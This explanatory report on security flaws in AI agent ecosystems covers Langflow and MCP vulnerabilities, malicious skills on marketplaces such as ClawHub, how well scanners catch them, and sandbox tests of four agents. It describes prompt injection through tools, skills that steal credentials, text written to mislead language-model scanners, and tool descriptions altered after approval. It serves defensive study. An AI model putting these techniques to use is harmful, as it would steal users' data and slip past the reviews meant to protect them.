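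Langflow has twice run code without checking who sent it. In one case, versions before 1.3.0 checked whether a custom box was valid by executing parts of its code, and did not require a login to do so. Anyone who could reach the server over the internet could therefore run programs on it. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Trend Micro reported in June that attackers were using it to add Langflow servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

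The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a feature that lets visitors run a published agent without an account. A visitor could send a replacement agent definition containing their own code, and Langflow would run it. CISA added the flaw to the same catalogue in March 2026. The security company Sysdig saw the first attacks within about 20 hours of the public advisory, so people who ran their own servers had very little time to update.

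Both attacks were real and ran with the server's permissions. Neither required anyone to import a stranger's workflow. The victims' only mistake was leaving a vulnerable version reachable from the internet. Flowise, a competing builder, had a comparable problem, which *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) attributes to insufficient authorisation around a feature that runs commands.

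In January 2026 the security company Endor Labs reported that attackers had also published malicious add-ons for n8n, a tool for automating tasks. Outsiders can extend n8n by publishing add-ons, called "community nodes", as npm packages. One malicious package posed as a Google Ads connector. It asked users to link their advertising account in an ordinary-looking form, then sent the access tokens to the attackers. n8n warns that community nodes have full access to the machine it runs on, so attackers who get a malicious node installed don't need to trick a model.

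This case involved add-ons, so it is not evidence that ready-made workflows have done harm. Like a prompt manifest from the LangSmith hub, a workflow file can include an address to send data to. It can also include a step that runs code, so anyone importing a workflow should check for both.

Builders can also inherit risks from the way MCP starts local servers. The user supplies a command, and the agent's software runs it. OX Security, quoted by Assured (2026), found that if the command does not start an MCP server, the software returns an error only after running it. If an application lets outsiders supply the command, they can run commands on the application's machine. OX Security found this weakness in many projects.

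### Trend Micro's review of 19,000 repositories

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, tried to estimate how many public MCP servers have exploitable flaws. They are researchers at Trend Micro, and they used AI models to search the source code of more than 19,000 repositories. Most of what the models found turned out not to matter:

| Step | Vulnerabilities remaining |
|---|---|
| A Gemini model flagged possible vulnerabilities | 17,558 |
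| The same model removed obvious mistakes | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers drew a random sample | 2,287 |
| A Claude model checked the sample | 438 |
| The researchers reviewed those by hand | 93 |

Only 4.1 percent of the sample proved exploitable. SQL injection was the most common flaw, followed by flaws that let an attacker run code. Of the 438 reports that reached the researchers, 56.4 percent were wrong or unimportant in context. For example, the model would flag an injection that could change a database, even though the server already let its users make such changes. The SQLite server's flaw might have belonged to this group in some set-ups.

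Oliveira and Fiser then multiply 4.1 percent by 19,000 and report the result, about 770 with a range of 600 to 1,650, as the number of repositories with an exploitable vulnerability. This is a mistake, because 4.1 percent is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that are exploitable, not a share of repositories. Applied to the roughly 15,000 flagged vulnerabilities, it gives about 610 exploitable ones. If each were in a different repository, they would affect about 3 percent of the collection. The true share would be lower, since the 93 confirmed cases came from 68 repositories.

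Accounting for other errors raises the estimate. The Claude model discarded 1,849 of the sampled vulnerabilities, and nobody checked those by hand. If it caught only 60 percent of the real ones, the researchers' pessimistic assumption, the total would be about 1,000. Flaws the first model missed would raise the total further.

The researchers also excluded missing authentication from their count because most MCP servers have no authentication. The same exclusion would have cut the share of servers with a serious weakness in Kraishan's census from roughly 7.6 percent to under 1 percent.

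Signs of AI-written code, such as emoji in the source, appeared in 42.6 percent of the repositories with confirmed flaws, against an estimate of at least 20 percent for the whole collection. This might not mean that AI assistants write less secure servers, because the 20 percent is a deliberately low estimate and program length could explain some of the difference. Long programs have more room for flaws, and they are also likely to have many error-handling blocks, which count as one of the signs.

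TrendAI's follow-up, *Stars Don't Save You*, combines the earlier findings with information from four directories of MCP servers, and describes 2,259 of 9,695 servers as having confirmed security issues. "Confirmed" is misleading if the issues are the AI models' findings, because so few of those survived the manual review. The average number of issues was highest in repositories with no development history of their own, mostly mirrors and forks that had inherited their problems from the code they copied.

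### A dataset of published vulnerabilities

He and colleagues counted publicly reported vulnerabilities by searching the CVE catalogue for records that mentioned MCP up to February 2026. They found 119, but MCP is also an abbreviation in other fields, such as chip design and healthcare. After removing duplicate, unrelated and incomplete records, they had 24.

Of these, 11 were in servers, 8 in client applications and 5 in the software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to build both. Three quarters arose because the code failed to check input before passing it to something powerful, such as a command line. Three of the flaws were in Anthropic's official server for Git, the version-control software. Its tools passed text from the agent into Git commands without checking it properly, so a prompt injection could have turned an ordinary request into a harmful command. Unlike the SQLite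 server, the Git server still had maintainers, who fixed the flaws in version 2025.12.17.

He and colleagues rate 21 of the 24 (87.5 percent) as critical or high in severity. Researchers are more likely to request a CVE number for a serious flaw than for a trivial one, so this figure doesn't show that most flaws in MCP software are severe. The dataset also can't show what share of servers is vulnerable, because it contains only servers with a known problem.

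Even the count depends heavily on who classifies the records. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a very similar search, also up to February 2026, returned 116 records. Its researchers judged 35 of them relevant to open-source MCP servers alone, while He and colleagues found only 11 in servers. Bug reports on GitHub then added 18 that the search had missed. The dataset is useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes developers make, but much less useful for estimating their frequency.

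### An audit of one agent's source code

Zhang and colleagues examined the program that runs the agent, instead of the servers it connects to. They collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover the flawed code. Twelve were critical and 134 were high in severity. The most common flaw, with 77 advisories, was a faulty check of whether a user was allowed to do something.

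That is a large number for three and a half months, but it reflects how much scrutiny OpenClaw received as well as the quality of its code. OpenClaw was extremely popular, so many people looked for flaws, and its maintainers published the findings. Another agent may have no advisories only because no one has looked for flaws in it.

The researchers wrote search rules based on the older advisories and tested them on 217 newer ones. The rules raised the share of flaws detected from 21.7 to 66.8 percent with one code analyser and from 13.8 to 75.1 percent with another. They counted a flaw as detected if the analyser raised any alert in a file that the fix changed, which is a generous standard. Still, the result suggests that agent developers keep making recognisable kinds of mistakes that general-purpose rules miss.

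The researchers ran the rules on the complete OpenClaw code of June 2026, and the two analysers raised 3,473 and 3,756 alerts. The researchers checked 50 and judged 6 correct. This 12 percent rate cannot be used to estimate the total number of undiscovered flaws, because the researchers spread the sample across the different rules instead of drawing it at random, and the rules that raised the most alerts produced no correct ones. They counted an alert as correct if the code matched the pattern in the rule, whether or not anyone had shown how to exploit it.

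The audit covered only OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues plausibly expect other agents to have similar weaknesses because those agents have similar parts, but they did not test this. None of these counts were designed to measure harm that arises only when several individually sound tools work together.

### When one repair reaches everyone

When developers share a library, one expert can fix a mistake for all of them. If a thousand developers each wrote their own database server, many would make the same mistake, and someone would have to find and fix it separately in each affected server.

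Early versions of the MCP SDK for TypeScript let a malicious web page reach an MCP server running on the visitor's own computer. Version 1.24.0 fixed this by turning on a protection by default. Developers got the protection when they next updated, even if they had never heard of the attack, so He and colleagues argue that work on SDKs brings especially large benefits for the effort. However, they don't report how many projects had updated. LangChain's fix for its serialisation flaw also depended on developers updating.

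A fix to shared code reaches everyone only if someone still maintains the code and publishes the fix where people install from, and users' software then accepts the update. No one was maintaining the SQLite server, and the Postgres server's fix was not published where people install from. Copied code usually doesn't receive updates because it has no link to the original.

Security advice conflicts on this last step. An application that always installs the newest version gets fixes quickly, but it would also have quickly installed the malicious LiteLLM release. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. Applications pinned to an older version were safe that day, but pinning also delays urgent fixes. Model Context Protocol recommends pinning servers to an exact version and updating the pin when a security fix appears. It also notes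 that the pin does not cover the server's own dependencies, which is how many people received LiteLLM.

PyPI suggests a compromise called a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within hours. The cooldown needs an exception for security fixes, and some update tools already make one by default. The exception is essential for servers exposed to the internet. Attackers were exploiting the second Langflow flaw within a day, so waiting three days to install the corrected version would have left a server open to attack.

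## What marketplace scanners detect and miss

Waiting a few days before installing a new version helps only if someone checks it in the meantime. On marketplaces, scanners do most of the checking.

### Patterns, judgement and test runs

Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice-matching skill contains a line that uploads her contracts to a stranger. A pattern-matching scanner compares the skill's files with a list of known warning signs, such as the hashes of known malware, the addresses of servers that attackers have used, and code that runs commands or reads passwords. The scan is quick and uses little computing power, and anyone can look up which rule raised an alert. But a match shows that the skill can upload files, not whether it should, so a backup tool would set off the same alert. The scanner may also miss a harmful request written in ordinary English.

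A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether an invoice matcher has any reason to upload contracts. However, *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the text can mislead the model, either with a harmless-sounding description or with instructions meant for the scanner. Pages of innocent documentation may also distract the model. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026), a model that read skills in full caught 37 of 82 confirmed malicious skills that posed as useful tools. The same model caught 68 when it read only the five passages in each skill that drew the most attention from a smaller model. Neither figure is a true detection rate, because the 82 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged.

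The scanner can also run the skill in a sandbox and record what happens. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a sandbox that logs tool calls, network activity, file operations, the programs a skill starts and any access to credentials. The researchers called a skill malicious only if they could trace a specific harmful act in the log to it, which is much stronger evidence than suspicious wording. But an attack may depend on a file or a request that never comes up in the test, so *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) cautions that a run without malicious behaviour does not show that a skill is benign. The benchmark's sandbox also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may not follow a skill's instructions as a user's agent would.

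*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) turns the test run into a controlled experiment. The scanner first reads the skill for behaviour that its stated purpose doesn't require. It then runs the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one that also contains bait, such as a file of fake passwords. If the agent sends the bait away only when the skill is present, the skill is the likely cause. If the suspicious behaviour has no chance to occur, SkillSentry reports the result as unresolved instead of safe. In one test it wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of benign skills, compared with 43 to 54 percent for scanners that relied on the judgement of a language model or agent.

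Running every skill takes a lot of resources. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calls sandbox testing the most accurate signal but hard to carry out for a whole registry. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ran only the skills that less resource-intensive checks had picked out.

### How many skills the marketplaces flag

In March 2026, the marketplaces' own scan reports flagged 46.8 percent of skills on ClawHub, 23 percent on skills.sh and 6 percent on Skills Directory. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from these three marketplaces and GitHub to find out how meaningful such figures are.

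The marketplaces flag skills as suspicious far more often than as malicious, so the first figure does not mean that nearly half of ClawHub was dangerous. When Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, took a snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May, the registry's automated review had rated 37.8 percent suspicious and only 0.3 percent (206 skills) malicious. They explain that a suspicious rating means users should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this rating, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was a genuine remote control for Roku televisions, but it could also receive commands in ways its documentation barely mentioned.

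The share of flagged skills also depends heavily on the scanner. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the marketplaces' scanners with one from Cisco and with their own analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.3:

| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
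| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The Cisco scanner flags similar shares of skills in the two marketplaces, so the gap between their published rates is partly a difference between scanners. A single scanner's rate can also change a great deal over time. By the end of May, VirusTotal flagged 8.0 percent of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result, down from an earlier, higher rate. Neither study explains the drop, which could come from changes in the scanner, the skills or the counting method.

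Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one of them flagged 8,402 of these skills (31 percent), but they seldom agreed:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any of five scanners would remove about 250 times as many skills as one that blocked only those flagged by all five.

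Scanners look for different things, so this disagreement doesn't prove that most of the alerts are wrong. In the ClawHub snapshot, VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent of the skills rated malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks mainly for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged only 6.8 percent of the malicious skills but 75.3 percent of those rated suspicious. A marketplace that acted only when both scanners flagged a skill would miss much of what each finds. The ratings are not an independent check, since they came from a language model that had been given the scanners' results.

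*After the Party* (2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with a reference standard built for the comparison. Only 50.7 percent of VirusTotal's flags matched the reference. The most sensitive scanner, which used a language model, found 61.1 percent of the items flagged in the reference.

### Comparing alerts with the source project

Many skills belong to larger software projects, and the project can explain behaviour that looks alarming in the skill alone. For example, a skill that reads cloud credentials makes sense in a project for deploying software to the cloud.

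Holzbauer and colleagues tested how often this was true. They started with 8,153 cases that both the Cisco scanner and their own analysis had rated as serious. Each case was a skill together with a GitHub repository that contained it. They left out ClawHub's skills, which had no such repository for comparison, and skills at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 cases at random from the rest and could download 2,887 of them. A language model then read parts of the skill, the project's introduction and up to three of the project's other files, and judged whether they were consistent with each other and whether the project itself looked malicious.

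Only 15 of the 2,887 serious alerts (0.52 percent) remained suspicious, which suggests that the great majority were false alarms.

The evidence has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Nobody has a reliable list of which skills are malicious, so they could not measure how often the language model was wrong. Two reviewers manually checked only 18 repositories and judged all of them benign. That is encouraging, but a sample of 18 would contain no malicious repositories about one time in twenty even if 15 percent of all the repositories were malicious. The result also can't be extended to ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest share of flagged skills and the largest known attacks.

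A more basic problem is that the method kept a case as suspicious only if the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an honest project could pass. The attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills copied the whole genuine project, so those skills would have closely matched the project around them. Comparing a skill with its project is a good way to explain false alarms, but it does not reliably show that a skill is safe.

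*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) traces false alarms to similar causes. Scanners often flag a skill for reading credentials, settings or environment variables, even when its task requires this. They can also flag ordinary instructions. One benign skill told the agent "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" as a step in a longer process, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to avoid user approval.

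### Scanning MCP servers

Scans of MCP servers produce even higher rates. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) describes MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different servers built in July 2026. The researchers used AI agents to work out what each server needed and repair failed installations, and got more than 37,288 servers working well enough to test. Existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

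This doesn't mean that half of the servers are safe, because a server with ten alerts has a real weakness if just one of them is correct. "Risky" also covers honest mistakes, so the figure is not an estimate of how many servers are malicious. A warning that applies to 97 out of 100 servers doesn't help a user choose between them. Accuracy also varies by the kind of alert, as Kraishan's manual checks in the registry census showed.

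### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

A scanner can do very well in a test and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags on a marketplace. Suppose it catches 90 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of benign ones. In a test with 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, it raises 95 alerts, and 90 of them (about 95 percent) are correct.

Now suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious. That is 0.2 percent, close to the rate in Liu and colleagues' census. The same scanner would give these results:

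| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 4,990 | 5,170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,810 | 94,830 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 alerts, or 3.5 percent, are now correct. The scanner makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but there are now 499 benign skills for every malicious one. In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of benign skills that it wrongly flags, then

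precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where precision is the share of alerts that are correct. When p is very small, precision depends mostly on f. A scanner that caught every malicious skill but still wrongly flagged 5 percent of benign ones would have a precision of just 3.9 percent. If it caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of benign skills, there would be about 100 false alarms, and precision would rise to 64 percent.

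The table also shows that a scanner with many false alarms can still be useful. About 0.02 percent of the skills that pass are malicious, a tenth of the rate before scanning. The benefit is smaller against an attacker who checks a skill with the same scanner before publishing it.

### MalSkills in a test and in the field

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the MalSkills scanner on 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills from ClawHub. It detected 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the benign ones, so it performed much like the scanner in this example.

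MalSkills combines rules with a language model and tries to connect evidence from different files. In one of the paper's examples, a skill contains instructions for the agent to bundle files for troubleshooting, a settings file that adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script that uploads it. Each file looks reasonable alone, so MalSkills builds a graph of how data moves between files. It searches the graph for known attack patterns and uses the language model to judge what the skill is doing.

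The researchers next ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two researchers independently reviewed every flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, 359 of them for stealing data. Precision was therefore 64.5 percent, down from 95 percent in the test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills outside the test. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because MalSkills also wrongly flagged a smaller share of benign skills outside the test, about 0.15 percent compared with 5 percent in it. At the test's rate, there would have been about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. The popular skills in the test were probably harder to judge than typical ones, perhaps because they do more and so contain more that looks risky. A balanced test can therefore make a scanner look better than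 it is, by hiding the effect of rarity, or worse, by using unusually difficult benign skills.

Nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills, so the number of malicious skills that MalSkills missed is unknown.

### Malicious skills on marketplaces that already scan

Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 were on marketplaces that already had scanners: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on skills.sh. Nobody had publicly reported these 262 skills. The marketplaces had not confirmed the findings when the researchers published them. Some of the ClawHub skills may already have been withdrawn, because the researchers cite ClawHub's GitHub archive as well as its live catalogue.

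Etteib and colleagues provide further evidence. They scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh, and two of them reviewed 359 flagged skills:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive security tools, not aimed at the user | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The reported precision of 83 percent excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. If none of those were malicious, precision would be 36 percent. The true value depends on the 121 disputed cases. Two people with security experience could not settle a third of the skills they read in full, so a scanner is unlikely to settle them either.

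Still, 48 of the 131 malicious skills were on ClawHub. The disguised ones included a "secure credential backup" that uploaded users' private keys and a stock analysis tool that sent all its traffic through someone else's server. In a sample of 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector caught 13 and the Cisco scanner caught 10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both scanners because Etteib and colleagues drew the sample from skills their own methods had flagged, but it shows that widely used scanners miss real attacks.

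These studies can't show what share of malicious uploads gets past the marketplaces' scanners, because researchers examining a catalogue don't see the skills a scanner has already blocked. The danger is real despite the many false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 malicious skills, and any one of them could steal data from everyone who installed it. Those 400 are 0.27 percent of the researchers' collection, a tiny fraction of the share that ClawHub's scanners flagged.

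### What scanners miss

Scanners often flag a malicious skill but don't rate it as serious enough to block. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* sorts 200 apparent misses by one scanner. In 119 cases, the scanner had raised a concern but rated it too low to block the skill. In 66, it had not identified the harmful part. The remaining 15 were errors in the benchmark's labels. A marketplace could catch many of the 119 by blocking skills that trigger lower-rated alerts, but it would also block more harmless skills.

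Tests of Cisco's scanner show how much depends on such choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined skills from several public collections and tested scanners on collections that they had set aside. Other studies used different skills and settings:

| Test | Language model used | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | 97% | 54% |
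| *MALSKILLS* | Yes | 96% | 23% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No | 91% | 55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The last test gave the scanner only each skill's main instructions and counted only its most serious alerts, which helps explain why it caught so little. The same scanner could look excellent or almost useless depending on which of these tests is used, so a marketplace should test a scanner on its own skills, with the settings it plans to use, before relying on it.

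Evidence from test runs seems to improve the balance between catching malicious skills and avoiding false alarms. Truong-Le and colleagues had a language model judge skills first from their files alone, then from the files and a record of a sandbox run. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious skills caught, rose from 0.70 to 0.85. With findings from pattern matching added, the system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones.

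Test runs also remain more effective when attackers adapt. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 malicious skills that changed in response to detection. Scanners that only read files largely failed after one or two rounds of changes, while tests that ran the skills still detected at least 19 of the 20.

No scan of a single skill at publication can detect every attack. The publisher can replace a web page after the review, and skills that are harmless alone can cause harm together.

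### What to do with an alert

A scanner that raises many false alarms can still be practical for someone with few components. Workloft's *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026) describes how the small company ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner raised 276 serious alerts, not counting thousands that a single rule raised about bundled packages. Workloft's staff read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven alerts were accurate, such as those about old skills that told the agent to read a file of credentials. The other 269 were false alarms, some about security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block.

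Workloft then planted ten malicious skills of its own, and the scanner stopped nine. It would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless components, so the company treats a block as a reason for human review.

A large marketplace can't do this for every alert. At ten minutes each, the 5,170 alerts in the example would take one reviewer about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, and publishers would keep uploading new skills. The marketplace could use cheaper checks to decide which alerts a person reads first. Holzbauer and colleagues spent only about $24 comparing their whole sample with its source projects. Reviewers could also start with skills that have many users, since a missed attack there would do the most damage.

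Marketplaces could also tell users more about what a scan covered. A "passed" badge doesn't show whether the scanner ran the skill or only read it, or whether it could examine the outside pages the skill uses. Koc and colleagues recommend showing the evidence behind each verdict. For the bookkeeper, "reads your invoice folder and contacts one outside address" would be more useful than a green tick or an unexplained warning, because she can judge whether an invoice matcher needs to do that.

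## Proposed common rules for shared components

A marketplace can show a bookkeeper that a skill reads her invoice folder and contacts one outside address, but the Agent Skills format has no way to enforce that description. The common formats are meant to let components from different publishers work together. They have far fewer rules about what a component may do than about compatibility, and they mostly rely on each developer to follow them.

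### What the standards require

In the MCP specification, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often tools are called, and sanitise outputs. It states each duty in three or four words, so two developers could both claim to comply while doing different things. For example, the duty to sanitise outputs can hardly mean that a mail server must remove every sentence that a model might wrongly treat as an instruction.

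The agent's application has fewer binding requirements. For example, it should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, but doesn't have to. A June draft of the Model Context Protocol specification's overview states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case and, according to the same page, the word is binding only in capitals. The page also states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles.

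| | MCP | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Servers validate inputs and control access. Applications distrust a server's claims about how its tools behave unless they trust the server, and show the full command before a one-click local installation. | A name and a description |
| Recommended or optional | Applications confirm sensitive calls and sandbox local servers. Servers announce changes to their tools. | A list of pre-approved tools |
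| Left to developers | Deciding which servers to trust | Signing, review and sandboxing |

The July version of MCP has some binding security requirements, although Mohiuddin assumes that MCP has none in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. For instance, applications must now check which login service sent a response before using the code in it, so that an attacker can't make them confuse two services (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This check protects the login but doesn't protect against a dishonest tool behind it. A malicious publisher can also ignore every duty that the specification places on servers.

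Some risks remain with developers by design. MCP software runs whatever command it receives for starting a local server. According to OX Security, as quoted in MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026*, Anthropic responded to this finding by declining to change the protocol and said that "sanitization is the developer's responsibility".

The Agent Skills format defines its allowed-tools field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", although the name suggests a limit on which tools a skill can use. If the invoice-matching skill listed the tool for running commands, an agent that honoured the field might run commands without asking the bookkeeper. The field is experimental, and support varies between agents. The format's validation tool checks a skill's header and the naming rules, but not whether the skill is safe.

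### Signatures and provenance

A publisher signs a component by using a secret key to compute a short code from its files. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. Provenance adds a signed statement, usually from the service that built the package, recording which source code the package was built from.

These techniques are well established in other software. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers in *Clawed and Dangerous* and found the techniques only weakly integrated into agent security research. Kraishan describes signing and provenance as largely absent among MCP servers.

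Provenance checks might have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases, which attackers uploaded directly to PyPI with a stolen token. An installer that accepted only packages with a valid provenance statement from the project's usual build service would have rejected them. But if the attackers had altered the build itself, a malicious package could still have carried a valid statement.

A signature also doesn't prove that the publisher is honest. The user hightower6eu, who uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, could have signed every one. The signatures would have linked the skills to one key, so agents could have rejected all of them once researchers had identified a few. This would work only if agents regularly checked a list of withdrawn keys and refused unsigned skills, since the attacker could otherwise republish without a signature. The attacker could also get around the block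 with a new key, unless the registry made it hard to obtain one. Chen and colleagues list revocation, the withdrawal of access already granted, among the most neglected areas of research.

AIR's skill with the replaceable web page would have passed a signature check too, because nobody altered its files.

### Fixed copies and versioned tool definitions

A registry that stores the files it reviewed can prevent someone who takes over an abandoned repository from replacing them. Storing the files also avoids dead links. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed by marketplaces were no longer in the linked repositories.

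A registry can't hold a remote MCP server's code to one version, but it could keep each version of the server's tool definitions, as Kraishan recommends. MCP allows a server to change its tools at any time. It recommends, but doesn't require, that the server notify applications that have asked to hear about such changes.

Suppose the bookkeeper approves a currency converter whose description reads "converts an amount between two currencies". A month later the publisher adds an instruction to send outgoing invoices to an outside address. If the registry and her agent both keep the approved definition, the agent can detect the change, suspend the tool and show her the new instruction.

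Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between an agent and its servers, compares each tool's definition with a stored baseline, and ranks changes by severity. If one of the program's own checks fails to run, it must block the call.

The ranking matters because harmless changes are so common that a user who had to approve every corrected typo would soon stop reading the changes. A new parameter or address is fairly easy to rank, but ranking a rewritten sentence requires judging plain English, which is difficult for scanners.

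Neither measure would reveal that the converter had started keeping a copy of every amount it received, because its definition would not have changed.

### Permissions that the software enforces

MCP servers can already describe their tools' behaviour with labels called annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints, covering whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server omits them, the application should assume the riskier answer. An application might use these hints to run a read-only tool without asking the user, but request confirmation before a deletion.

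A dishonest server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The maintainers therefore distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which something else has to enforce. They recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

Better hints could still help when servers are honest. If labels marked which tools handle private data, which bring in untrusted text and which can send information out, an application could warn the user when one session combined all three. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, but the Model Context Protocol project still listed that proposal and related ones as drafts in spring 2026.

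Pirch and colleagues suggest a permission model closer to that of mobile phones. A skill would declare the access it needs, the user would approve the list, and the agent's software would check every tool call against it. The invoice matcher might declare that it reads two folders and doesn't use the network. If its script then tried to upload a contract, the software would block the upload.

Such a rule would probably have stopped rankaj, the weather skill that read the agent's API keys, because a weather skill doesn't need access to the file that holds them. It wouldn't have stopped money-radar, which did harm through the advice it gave. The email skill that added a hidden recipient needed permission to send email, so only a limit on recipients would have helped.

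A skill's instructions are harder to restrict than its scripts. A script runs as a separate program, which the software running the agent can confine. But the software can't reliably tell which tool calls result from a skill's instructions, so it might have to apply the skill's limits to everything the agent does while those instructions remain in the prompt. This would interrupt unrelated work.

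Users may also approve too much access out of habit, so it helps to request less at the start. The Model Context Protocol recommends that an application begin with low-risk read access and ask for more only when the agent first attempts something that needs it.

GitHub's system for automated workflows, for example, runs its MCP server in read-only mode and sends any changes through a separate job with its own permissions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP. A gateway controls which tools the agent can see. But few people use protection like this when it is optional. Only about 17 percent of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server, according to Model Context Protocol.

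### What isolation stopped in a test of four agents

Isolation limits what a component can reach, regardless of what its publisher declared or what the model decides. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues used the design of operating systems to examine how well agents enforce such limits. An operating system protects each program's memory without relying on other programs to behave correctly, and the researchers argue that an agent's software should likewise treat the model as untrusted.

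They attacked four agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused alternative that runs many of its tools in sandboxes; Nanobot, a much smaller agent; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter. They mostly kept the default settings but turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its makers recommend. They reset the machine to a clean state before each attack. A monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did, so the result didn't depend on the agent's report. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts.

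There were 16 attacks, though some didn't apply to every agent. The table shows how many succeeded out of those that applied:

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other users' data, other skills' data and the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
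| The machine's secrets and the agent's own code and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it was meant to stop. The three sandboxed agents blocked 13 of the 15 attacks on the machine's secrets and the agent's code and settings, and the researchers attribute the two failures to minor mistakes. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none. The researchers single out IronClaw because few attacks on it succeeded, but the same number succeeded against Nanobot, even though more of the attacks applied to it.

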